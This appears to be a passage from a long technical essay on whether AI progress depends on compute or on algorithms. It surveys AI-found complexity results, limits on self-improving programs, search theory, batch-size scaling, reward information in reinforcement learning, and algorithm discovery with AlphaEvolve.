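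The improvement sets in extremely slowly as n grows. If the unspecified constant is one and the logarithms are base 2, the exponent is still n/2 when n is 2^256, roughly a thousandth of the number of atoms in the observable universe. That means about 1.41^n steps, more than the older methods need.

The actual algorithms are even further from practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (the puzzle's conditions). No computer could store a larger input. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved Anthropic's version. On formulas with as many clauses as variables, the improved version would overtake the best earlier methods for counting solutions at about 2^420 clauses. Majdoddin also proved that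 a class of similar algorithms cannot overtake earlier methods on general formulas with fewer than about 2^6000 variables, whatever their constants, so a usable version would need a different idea.

Much of the theory built on the Exponential Time Hypothesis survives with small changes. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many lower bounds derived from that hypothesis also follow, with a slightly smaller exponent, from a weaker one from 1990. The weaker hypothesis rules out only running times such as 2^(n^0.99), where n is raised to a fixed power below one, and the new algorithms are not that fast.

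Fortnow adds that the new algorithm brings no improvement for other famous hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Researchers also don't know whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, a question called P versus NP. Until they do, they can't rule out a fast algorithm for 3-SAT.

Anthropic disproved two more conjectures in the same month, as Bill Gasarch describes in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). One held that no algorithm can tell whether three numbers in a list of n add up to zero in n^c steps, for any c below 2. Anthropic found an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps, which saves about 1% on a list of a million numbers, before constant factors. The other held that finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network of n points takes about n³ steps,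 and Anthropic reduced this to n^2.9995.

Gasarch also published a note from two years earlier explaining why he believed all three conjectures. His evidence was little more than his own opinion and the fact that many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms. Anyone who concludes that current training methods are nearly optimal because experts have not found much better ones is relying on the same kind of evidence.

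How the 3-SAT algorithm was found is relevant to the dependence claim. According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model found its core without human input while producing 14 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models write. If the model used a trillion parameters (its internal numbers) for each token, with two operations per parameter, the discovery would have taken about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a few millionths of a 10²⁵-FLOP training run.

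That figure leaves out the compute used for training the model and for any failed attempts. Failures can be common. Fortnow notes that OpenAI's AI solved under 10% of the problems the company gave it. People can also build on such a discovery without much computation. In *An elementary refutation of ETH*, Cook (2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass wrote an 18-page elementary proof within about a month, with extensive help from ChatGPT.

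The example does not apply directly to AI research. A mathematician can check an algorithm's running time by reading a proof, but a developer usually has to train a model to find out whether a new training method works.

### What a program can gain by rewriting itself

A different limit applies to programs that improve themselves without learning anything from outside. In 2008 Matt Mahoney, a specialist in data compression, posted a model of such programs to the SL4 mailing list. *Re: A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) reproduces part of the discussion. Mahoney wanted to define recursive self-improvement so that the program uses no information beyond what it had at the start, which excludes ordinary machine learning because it takes in data. The program must already know its goal and be able to test whether its successors are getting closer to it.

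Such a program gains almost no algorithmic information, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given text. Suppose a program P₁ writes a successor P₂, which writes P₃, and so on, with no input and no random choices. Anyone who has P₁ can reproduce the millionth version by running the chain and stopping at the millionth step. To specify version n, one needs only P₁, the number n and a short instruction:

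K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + a small remainder

where K is algorithmic information. After a billion rewrites, log₂ n is about 30 bits, as much as four letters of text.

This rules out a large gain in information but not in ability, because the measure ignores running time. A short program that plays perfect chess by exhaustive search contains, in principle, all the information in a complete table of best moves, but no computer could finish running it. If the program rewrote itself to find the same moves in a second, it would gain almost nothing by this measure but would be unbeatable in practice. Denis argued that self-rewriting is "only an illusion", since a fixed program can achieve the same by changing its data. He accepted, however, that a program could improve by solving the same problems with less time and memory.

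AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, comes close to a real case. It learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. After four hours it outperformed Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. Apart from the random numbers used in training, it had gained very little algorithmic information. It needed computation, and DeepMind used about 5,000 specialised chips to generate the practice games.

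Some problems have no fastest algorithm. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that for any computable speedup, however large, there is a problem for which every program can be replaced by another that is faster by at least that much on all but finitely many inputs. If the speedup reduces the number of steps to its logarithm, then on large enough inputs a program that takes 2^1000 steps can be replaced by one that takes at most 1,000. The faster program can be replaced in the same way, and so on without end, though each improvement may appear only on still larger inputs.

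Despite Blum's theorem, there is a limit to how fast programs can get on a real chip. A chip can hold only finitely many inputs and programs, so one of those programs must be the fastest on any given set of inputs. Blum constructed the problems in his theorem specially for the proof, and they do not resemble the tasks that people give to AI. Even for these problems, a self-improving program could not count on finding the faster versions. Blum showed in 1971 that when the speedups are large enough, no general procedure can turn every program for such a problem into its faster version.

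## The mathematics of chance and search in learning

Training a neural network is a search through possible settings of its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Each setting has a loss, a measure of its error, and the goal is to find one where the loss is low. The search can fail even when a good setting exists, just as a developer can fail to find a better program that exists.

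Developers usually start this search from random weights and feed in the training examples in random order. In reinforcement learning, the model also picks its actions partly at random. The usual argument for the dependence claim starts from this role of chance. But the number of trials a search needs depends on each trial's odds of success, and a better algorithm can change those odds.

### The price of a lucky guess

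If each try succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p tries on average. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Worse Than Random* measures this difficulty in bits. A result that one random try in 4,096 would achieve represents 12 bits of optimisation, because 2¹² is 4,096. A hundred bits would take about 10³⁰ random tries. A company that doubles its chips therefore gains one bit in a blind search.

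Yudkowsky's example is a lock that opens to a sequence of four numbers, each from 0 to 19, which allows 160,000 combinations. Guessing at random without remembering past guesses takes 160,000 tries on average, while trying each combination once takes about 80,000. Knowing how the lock works can save far more tries. Many three-number dials accept any number within two of the right one, so a thief can try only every fifth number in each position, which cuts the work 125-fold.

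Knowledge of this kind is most of what makes neural networks trainable. For each weight, the gradient of the loss shows how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Measuring this for a billion weights one at a time would take a billion runs of the model. Backpropagation, an algorithm that works backwards from the error, computes all billion values with about as much computation as three runs.

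The gradient gives the slope only near the current weights, so the starting point can matter. If two units in the same layer started with identical weights, they would receive identical corrections and remain copies of each other. Random starting weights prevent that. Some random starts can also lead to better results than others, so a developer can train from several and keep the best result. If one start in a thousand leads to a good solution, a thousand starts have a 63% chance of including at least one that does.

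### The best of many tries

Many searches produce a range of better and worse results, with no clear point of success. Suppose the results follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and a company keeps the best one. The best of 100 tries lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000,000 about 4.9, so the additional 999,900 tries gain only about 2.4 more.

A better method of proposing candidates shifts the whole distribution. If it raises the mean by one standard deviation, the best of 100 tries reaches 3.5 standard deviations above the old mean, which would take the old method about 2,600 tries. Matching the new method's best of a million would take the old one more than 200 million. The compute saved by a better proposal method therefore grows with the amount of searching a company does.

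These figures depend on the shape of the curve. If the chance of a result better than x instead falls only as 1/x², a few results are far better than the rest, and the best of a million tries is typically 100 times as good as the best of a hundred. Research ideas may be more like this, since a few of them, such as the transformer, have mattered far more than most.

The company also has to recognise the best candidate. If measurement errors vary as much as true quality does, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates is on average only 1.8 standard deviations above the mean in true quality, instead of the 2.5 expected with perfect measurement. Repeating each test reduces the error but uses more compute, so part of the compute needed for search goes to checking candidates.

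### Running every program at once

In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin published a search method that is, in one sense, the best possible for any problem whose solutions a computer can check. *Universal Search* (2003), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes a simple version. The method goes through a list of all possible programs, giving half of the computing time to the first, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third, and so on, until one of them prints a correct solution. If program number i is the fastest, the search takes at most 2^i times as long as that program would take alone, and this factor does not grow with the size of the problem.

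Levin's method already includes every better algorithm, but people still need to look for them because the method is usually slower by an astronomical factor. If the search divides its time according to program length, the factor for a program of 100 bits, about a dozen letters of text, is roughly 10³⁰. A problem that this program solves in one second would take the universal search about three trillion times the age of the universe. Hutter found a variant with a factor of only five, but it adds a large fixed amount of computing time.

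Nearly everything that makes a practical algorithm valuable is therefore in the factor that Levin's theorem leaves out. Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, doubts that this factor has to be so large. Human brains evolved for life in the trees, yet people prove deep theorems, so he suspects that people have an efficient and fairly universal way of guessing, though he presents this only as a feeling.

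Levin also explains that such a guesser would need a programming language that describes the right program in few bits, because every wasted bit doubles the search time. A language that describes useful programs in 20 fewer bits would therefore cut the search time about a millionfold. A language model trained on human code has a similar advantage over blind search, because it gives sensible programs a much higher probability than random strings of symbols.

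### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

A search method that does better than average on some problems must do worse on others. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods perform equally well on average over every possible problem, provided they never try the same candidate twice. For example, if there are three candidates and each is either good or bad, there are eight possible problems. Whichever two candidates a method tries, it finds a good one in six of the eight.

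This result still allows a general-purpose learner to do better than chance on real problems. The average gives equal weight to every possible table of scores, and almost all such tables have no pattern. For a million candidates labelled good or bad, fewer than one table in a thousand can be compressed by more than 10 bits. In real training, a small change to a good set of weights usually gives another fairly good set. Gradient descent exploits that regularity and would be useless on a table without one.

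The theorems imply that a method's advantage comes from assumptions that fit the problem, as those of convolutional networks fit pictures. They do not limit algorithms any more than hardware. They count tries without including how much computation each one takes, so they do not imply an advantage for someone with more chips, who can simply make more tries.

### How far extra processors can speed up training

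The exact gradient is an average over all the training data, so calculating it would mean processing the whole data set before every step. Developers instead estimate it from a random batch of examples, and quadrupling the batch halves the typical error. The steps have to run one after another, but within a step different chips can process different examples at the same time, so larger batches are one of the main ways to use more chips on a single training run.

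McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how much a larger batch helps. Let G be the true gradient, H the matrix that describes how the slope changes from place to place, and Σ the covariance of the gradients from single examples, a measure of their noise. After a step of size ε using a batch of B examples, the expected loss is approximately

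L − ε|G|² + ½ε² · (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

The second term is the gain from going downhill. The last is the loss from overshooting, which noise makes worse; tr(HΣ) adds up the noise, weighted by curvature. With the best choice of ε, the loss falls in one step by

ΔL = ΔL_max ÷ (1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = tr(HΣ) ÷ GᵀHG

Doubling the batch size nearly doubles the progress per step when the batch is much smaller than the noise scale, B_noise, but adds almost nothing when the batch is much larger, because the gradient estimate is already close to exact.

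For a whole training run to a given loss, this leads to two relations:

S = S_min · (1 + B_crit/B)

E = E_min · (1 + B/B_crit)

S is the number of steps and E is the number of examples processed. S_min is the fewest steps that can reach the target loss, even with enormous batches, and E_min is the fewest examples that can reach it, even with tiny batches. The critical batch size, B_crit, equals E_min divided by S_min, and the theory predicts it to be close to the noise scale.

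| Batch size | Steps, as a multiple of the minimum | Data processed, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × B_crit | 11 | 1.1 |
| B_crit | 2 | 2 |
| 10 × B_crit | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 × B_crit | 1.01 | 101 |

Suppose a company raises its batch size from B_crit to ten times that, and adds chips in proportion so that each step takes as long as before. The run finishes 1.8 times as fast but processes 5.5 times as much data. Another tenfold increase in both batch size and chips would shorten this faster run by only 8%.

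McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on eight tasks, including image recognition and the video game Dota 2. The noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten.

Later experiments on language models mostly support the trade-off but not the noise scale as a measure of it. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) resumed training two models from various saved checkpoints, trying several batch sizes at each to find the largest that did not worsen the loss. This critical size started near zero, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or about 17 million tokens. The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) therefore treats the noise scale as a useful intuition, not an exact estimate. By starting with small batches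 and doubling them twice, Merrill and colleagues trained a model to a slightly better loss in 43% fewer steps.

*Power Lines* (2025) found that the relation between steps and data fitted its results well, except at very small batch sizes. The critical batch size grew roughly as the square root of the amount of training data and did not depend on model size. If that holds, a run with 100 times the data can use batches ten times larger, but its minimum number of steps also rises tenfold. Larger batches alone could not keep the run as short, however many chips it used.

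The results in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) conflict more seriously with the theory. Many developers now keep the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, constant for most of training and lower it only at the end. Zhou and colleagues found that during the constant phase, small batches needed less data to reach a high loss, as the theory predicts, but more data to reach a low one. However, they trained with one fixed learning rate, while McCandlish and colleagues assumed the best step size for each batch size. Small batches are noisier and generally need smaller steps, which could explain at least part of the reversal.

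The algorithm also affects how many chips are useful. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, tuned five optimisers separately at each batch size. SOAP gave the lowest loss for batches from 128,000 to about a million tokens, but at two million Shampoo was best and SOAP was third. They also increased the batch size sixteenfold partway through training while keeping small-batch updates in 768 of about 85 million directions in the space of weights. This removed 35% to 59.5% of the loss penalty from the larger batch over the next 8% of training. A few steep directions thus cause much of the harm from large batches, and a better optimiser might treat them separately.

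*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that, on a model with 72 billion parameters, the optimiser Muon worked well with batches twice as large as those used with AdamW, the usual choice. Larger batches can be split across more chips, so a new algorithm can make additional chips useful. The contributions of hardware and algorithms therefore cannot simply be added together.

The limit applies only to how much sooner a given run can finish. A company with spare chips can also train a larger model or test several ideas at once.

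### How much a reward can teach

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and training makes the actions that earned a reward more likely. Often the only feedback on a long attempt is whether it passed. If attempts pass with probability p, that result carries at most

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass-or-fail result gives an average of 1 bit of information when half the attempts pass, because the result is then as unpredictable as a coin toss. At a pass rate of 1%, the average is about 0.08 bits, because nearly every attempt fails and the result is easy to predict. At a pass rate of one in 100,000, it is about 0.0002 bits.

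*sft v rl* (2025) repeats an example from the AI researcher John Schulman, in which a model makes 32 attempts at each of 10,000 problems. Each attempt supplies at most one bit, so the results contain at most 320,000 bits. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that for most of pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, it gains about 3 bits from each token. At that rate, 10,000 tokens of text would supply about 30,000 bits, compared with at most one from an attempt of the same length. The attempt also takes more computing time than training on the text, as *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) explains, because the model has to write it token by token, and much of that time is spent loading data from memory.

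Low pass rates make this worse. *bits per sample* assumes that raising the pass rate from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 takes as much compute as raising it from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. On that assumption, most of the compute is spent while the pass rate is so low that each attempt provides almost no information. Many training methods also learn only from differences between attempts at the same problem. If such a method makes 32 attempts at a problem with a 1% pass rate, there is a 72% chance that they all fail and it learns nothing from them.

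Yet a few bits can greatly change what a model does. Suppose a model already uses a winning strategy in one attempt out of 1,024. Ten bits are enough to single out that strategy, and a model that then used it every time would go from almost always failing to always passing. The hard part is finding the strategy, which takes 1,024 attempts on average, and those attempts together provide only about 11 bits. A better pretrained model needs fewer attempts because it starts with a higher pass rate.

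Denser feedback can reduce the computation needed much further. Suppose a model is writing a 20-step proof and guesses each step correctly half the time. If it learns only whether the whole proof is right, it needs about a million complete attempts, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. If a checker marks each step before the model goes on, the model needs about two guesses per step, or 40 in total, on the same hardware. *sft v rl* makes the same point in terms of information. When every token gets its own reward, the information available can grow with the length of the attempt, so one bit per attempt is a design choice, not a limit of reinforcement learning.

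The denser feedback needs a source, though, and it has to be correct. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it leads towards the theorem. Human graders or other models can judge that, but they cost money and make some errors.

### Whether randomness helps in itself

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that randomness has no power of its own to improve an algorithm. If adding it helps, then some step of the original algorithm must have been doing worse than random, like a thief who keeps trying 0-0-0-0 on a combination lock. Anyone who knows enough to see this can usually use that knowledge to design a better method without randomness. Yudkowsky allowed exceptions for opponents who try to predict one's choices, and for cases where using all one's knowledge would take more computation than it saves.

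A randomised algorithm is a mixture of non-random ones, one for each sequence of random numbers it might draw. Its average result is the average of their results, so at least one of them must do as well or better.

Yudkowsky's *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* addresses an apparent counterexample. A program predicts yes or no by polling n experts, and halves an expert's weight each time that expert is wrong. If the best expert makes m mistakes, a program that follows the weighted majority makes at most 2.41(m + log₂ n) mistakes. A program that picks its answer at random, in proportion to the weights, makes at most 1.39m + 2 ln n on average. With 16 experts and 100 mistakes by the best, the limits are about 251 and 145.

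Yudkowsky replied that these are worst-case limits, which in effect assume an opponent who can foresee every choice of the first program but not the random choices of the second. Following the majority should do better in an ordinary environment, and a commenter found that it did in a simulation of experts with independent errors.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson agreed in the comments that randomness never helps on average if one knows how likely each input is, but argued that it can help a great deal if one has to be ready for any input. In his example, a program must find out which half of a string of n bits contains ones, given that there are exactly n/4 of them, all in the same half. A program that checks the bits in a fixed order has to check n/4 + 1 of them in the worst case. A program that checks random positions finds a one with probability 1/4 each time, so it needs about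 four checks on average, whatever the string. For a million bits, the random program still needs about four checks on average, while the fixed-order program may need 250,001.

On a typical string, a fixed order that alternates between the halves would also need only a few looks. The advantage of randomness is that it protects against bad inputs, and Yudkowsky and Aaronson disagreed mainly about how much such inputs matter. Yudkowsky thought that a programmer should use what is known about the likely inputs instead of preparing for the worst case. Aaronson objected that programmers usually have only a vague idea of what the inputs will be. The later essay *The Power of Noise* (2014) largely supports Aaronson's view.

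Bad inputs can arise without a malicious opponent. Quicksort, a common sorting method, repeatedly picks one item and divides the rest into those that come before it and those that come after. A simple version always picks the first item. Lists that are already in order are common, and on one with a million names this version makes about 500 billion comparisons. If it picks items at random, it makes about 25 million on average. Yudkowsky's principle also holds here, since merge sort uses no randomness and needs even fewer comparisons.

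Nobody knew in 2008 whether programmers could always replace randomness with so little extra computation. Aaronson wrote that most researchers expected they could, at least for yes-or-no problems that a randomised program solves in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. They expected at most a polynomial slowdown. Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson had proved in 1997 that this follows if certain problems require exponentially large circuits. Even a polynomial slowdown can be too much in practice. Programmers can test whether a number is prime without randomness, but they normally use a randomised test because it is much faster.

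Most of the random numbers in AI training come from pseudorandom generators, which are fixed programs whose output looks random. A training run restarted from the same seed repeats exactly if the chips do their arithmetic in the same order. Yudkowsky points out that a programmer whose search works badly changes the probabilities the search assigns to candidates, rather than looking for a purer source of randomness.

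## Experiments on random search, repeated sampling and reinforcement learning

Developers have to choose a network's hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that training does not adjust. Many used to pick a few values for each and try every combination, a method called grid search. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) found that trying random combinations produced models at least as good in a small fraction of the computing time.

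Bergstra and Bengio explain that most hyperparameters hardly matter. With two hyperparameters and 64 trials, a grid tests only eight values of each, while random search tests 64. If only one of the two matters, 56 of the grid's 64 trials repeat a value of that hyperparameter that was already tested. Grid search did worse than random search, as one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument, and switching to random search required no new hardware.

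Search can also take the place of training. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained versions of AlphaZero to play Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A program could reach a given strength through more training or more search during play, and a simple relationship linked the two amounts of compute. Jones had expected compute to be much less useful during play than during training. He suggests that search can replace training because it has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

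Hex strength also behaved as if each program picked its strategy from a pool whose size was proportional to its compute, and the program with the better strategy won. Under this model, a program with twice its opponent's compute wins about two games in three. Jones warned that this pattern might be specific to Hex, which has very simple rules.

### Many attempts at the same problem

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured what a language model gains from extra attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, it fixed 56% at least once, more than the 43% that the best system of the time fixed in a single attempt. Across several tasks and models, the share of problems solved often rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of attempts.

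If every bug had been equally hard, five attempts would have fixed 58%. The model needed 250 because the bugs varied greatly in difficulty, and most of the extra attempts went to bugs it almost never solved. More processing power can therefore make up for a weaker model, but it takes a lot. Something also has to pick out the successful attempt. Brown and colleagues found that the gains carried over fully to coding and formal proofs, where software tests and proof checkers can do this.

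### How far reinforcement learning improves with compute

Reinforcement learning uses attempts to change the model itself. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours studying how the results depend on compute and method. Most of their experiments trained a model with eight billion parameters on maths problems whose answers a program can check. They kept 1,000 problems out of training and regularly measured the model's average pass rate on them. The pass rate R followed an S-shaped curve:

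R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, C is the compute used, and A is the level the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. When B is 2, reaching 90% of the gain takes three times as much compute as reaching half, and reaching 99% takes 3.3 times as much as reaching 90%.

A new method can raise A, which makes the final model better, or change B and C_mid, which gets the model to the same level sooner. Khatri and colleagues found examples of both.

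| Change | Final pass rate (A) | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Sending new weights at once to the chips that generate attempts | About the same | Faster |
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | Rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | No clear gain |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher | Slower at first |
| Larger batches | Higher | Slower at first |

The more precise arithmetic removes small numerical differences between the chips that generate attempts and the chips that train the model on them. If the fitted curve is right, no amount of compute would have raised the less precise version's pass rate above 0.52. The change therefore has no finite compute-equivalent gain for pass rates between 0.52 and 0.61.

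But whether a change affects the final level or mainly the speed depends on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid them one at a time in runs of 16,000 chip-hours. Most versions now reached about the same final level and differed mainly in speed. For example, going back to an older loss function lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77 but hardly affected A. Several of the changes seem to fix the same instability, so once a recipe includes some of them, the others add little.

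A later paper, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), casts doubt on how well anyone can measure A. It reports that the curve flattens only late in training, at more compute than most researchers can afford. Before that, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits the results about as well. In maths, both the curve and the line gave reliable predictions up to about twice the compute used to fit them, but they were less reliable in coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues' main test also extended to twice the compute used for fitting. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000.

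These levels are limits of particular recipes, and most of the changes that raised them used the same chips, so they don't support the claim that hardware fixes the maximum. The experiments support the dependence claim better. ScaleRL combines methods that other researchers had already published, yet finding a good combination took several times the compute of the largest training run. Short runs could also be misleading, because small batches looked better at first and larger ones overtook them later. Curve fitting reduces the compute needed for this search, but each candidate still needs a run long enough to fit a curve to.

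### New abilities or better odds

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems. They tested models on maths, coding and image-based problems before and after this training, using a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds.

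The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On a set of maths problems called Minerva, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not explain this, because Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on 25 school maths problems that it rarely solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

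The training thus made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, but made some rare ones rarer. In one run, the single-attempt pass rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. The choice of algorithm made little difference. With each of six algorithms, single-attempt performance stayed between 42.6 and 43.9 points below the original model's pass@256. Khatri and colleagues found larger differences between methods, but they trained for much longer and included loss functions that Yue and colleagues had not tested.

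Later experiments have repeated the main result, with some qualifications. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter model's single-attempt score by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school maths problems that a small model failed before training but solved afterwards. When given up to 64 attempts at each problem, the original model also solved all 29. In a separate run, however, 2,000 training steps beyond an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when the marking ignored the format of the answers.

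Longer training may therefore do more than the experiments by Yue and colleagues suggest, a possibility they left open. Khatri and colleagues describe an earlier project, ProRL, that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 chip-hours and found solution strategies that the original model lacked. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems, can also take a model beyond its original abilities. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), however, describes the question as debated.

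Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines an expansion of ability as solving at least one problem that the original model could not solve in any number of attempts. This standard is very demanding because, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even a program that picks words at random would eventually write a correct solution.

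The number of attempts a model needs to solve a problem matters more for the speed of AI progress than whether it could solve the problem in principle. A model that succeeds every time, instead of once in 64 attempts, needs about 64 times less compute to use and no checker to pick out the right answer. Reinforcement learning can therefore be a large algorithmic gain even if it only makes correct answers more likely, although it requires many attempts during training.

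Yue and colleagues found one method, distillation, that clearly widened the range of problems a model could solve. A model distilled from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its original version at every number of attempts, though part of that gain came from the compute used for DeepSeek-R1.

### Random changes to a trained model

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out what a model can already do, a much cruder search might do the same. Evolution strategies are one such method. They make N copies of a model, add random noise to every weight in each copy, and score the copies on a task. They then move the original weights θ towards the noise that scored well:

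θ_new = θ_old + α · (1/N) · Σ rₙεₙ

Here εₙ is the noise added to copy n, rₙ is that copy's score relative to the others, and α is the step size. The method needs no backpropagation. Many researchers thought it would not work for models with billions of weights until Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used it to train all the weights of such models. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes their results as competitive with reinforcement learning in many domains.

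*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) removed even the repeated steps. Its method, RandOpt, makes up to 5,000 randomly altered copies of a trained model, tests each once, keeps the best 50 and combines their answers by vote. On models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, it mostly matched or beat evolution strategies and two standard forms of reinforcement learning that used the same training compute. Because the copies do not depend on each other, 200 chips could test 2,000 of them in 3.2 minutes. The resulting group of voting copies solved 70% of a set of number puzzles called Countdown.

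The comparison makes random guessing look better than it is, for two reasons. First, RandOpt runs 50 models for every answer, while the reinforcement learning methods mostly ran one. When Gan and Isola also used voting over 50 answers with the standard methods, those methods reached about 79% on Countdown after 500 steps. Gan and Isola could train a single model to imitate the 50 using about 2% of the original training compute, but it lost some accuracy. Second, much of RandOpt's improvement came from formatting. On school maths problems, putting correct answers into the required format added 19.0 percentage points, and solving problems that the model had previously got wrong added 12.3.

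RandOpt, which guesses billions of numbers at random, scored near zero on untrained networks of every size. Among trained models, it did not help the 0.1-billion-parameter GPT-2 and helped a 0.5-billion-parameter model only slightly, but it brought large gains from about 1.5 billion parameters. Gan and Isola found that the share of random changes that improved a model by a given amount rose steadily with model size.

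Pretraining thus changes the odds that determine how long a search takes. A company that has spent heavily on pretraining can adapt its model with almost any method, and the later improvement is partly due to the earlier compute. But pretraining itself needed gradient descent, an algorithm that random guessing could not replace on any existing hardware. RandOpt's improvement also levelled off, even when Gan and Isola plotted it against the logarithm of the number of guesses, and they suggest that going further may require more structured search.

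### Searching for better algorithms with AI

The dependence claim concerns the search for algorithms, which AI systems now carry out. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that combines language models with evolutionary search. A user supplies a starting program and a second program that scores any candidate. AlphaEvolve shows earlier programs and their scores to a language model, which proposes changes to the code. The system runs and scores the new version, then adds it to a database that it draws on for the next round. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations.

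Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 when Strassen's method is applied repeatedly.

Google uses several of AlphaEvolve's other discoveries in its operations. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers on average 0.7% of the computing resources in Google's data centres. A better way of dividing up large matrix multiplications made one important routine 23% faster and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. AlphaEvolve also sped up the attention calculation in one transformer by 32%.

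These savings are small next to the growth in training compute. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, a 1% saving equals between two and three days of growth, and a developer would need about 150 independent savings of this size each year to match that growth. The engineering time saved may matter more, since AlphaEvolve took days on the matrix routine and engineers would have needed months.

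Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports wider use a year later. Google now regularly uses the system to help design its AI chips, so better algorithms also help improve hardware. In two days, it found new rules for managing cache memory, a job that used to take people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models, and the software company Schrödinger sped up the training and use of its chemistry models about fourfold. These gains are far larger than 1%, perhaps because the companies had optimised their code less than Google had. Google DeepMind gives no new total for the compute saved across its own data centres.

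### More tries, better proposals or better checking

The number of tries has fallen as the systems have improved. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used millions of samples from small language models, and Novikov and colleagues write that thousands are enough for AlphaEvolve. *The Little Scientist* (2026) reports that a later system, ShinkaEvolve, found record solutions to several tasks with as few as 150. Compute has fallen less than the number of tries, because a large model uses more compute per proposal than a small one.

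Novikov and colleagues tested how much proposals matter by removing parts of AlphaEvolve. In one version, the language model always started from the same initial program, so it could not build on earlier discoveries. Others left out background information about the problem or used only a small language model. Each version did clearly worse over the compute budget on the tasks where they tried it. More tries with a weaker method were therefore a poor substitute for the full system, though the experiments covered only two mathematical tasks, with three runs of each.

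Other experiments measured the savings. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that tries to pack circles of the greatest total size into a square. With 26 circles, a simple search needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full system. With 32, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's packing, by less than 0.1%. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) gave the language model results from a search of the scientific literature. On a circle-packing task, its best score rose from 2.735 to 2.981, and it reached its best score in four generations instead of ten.

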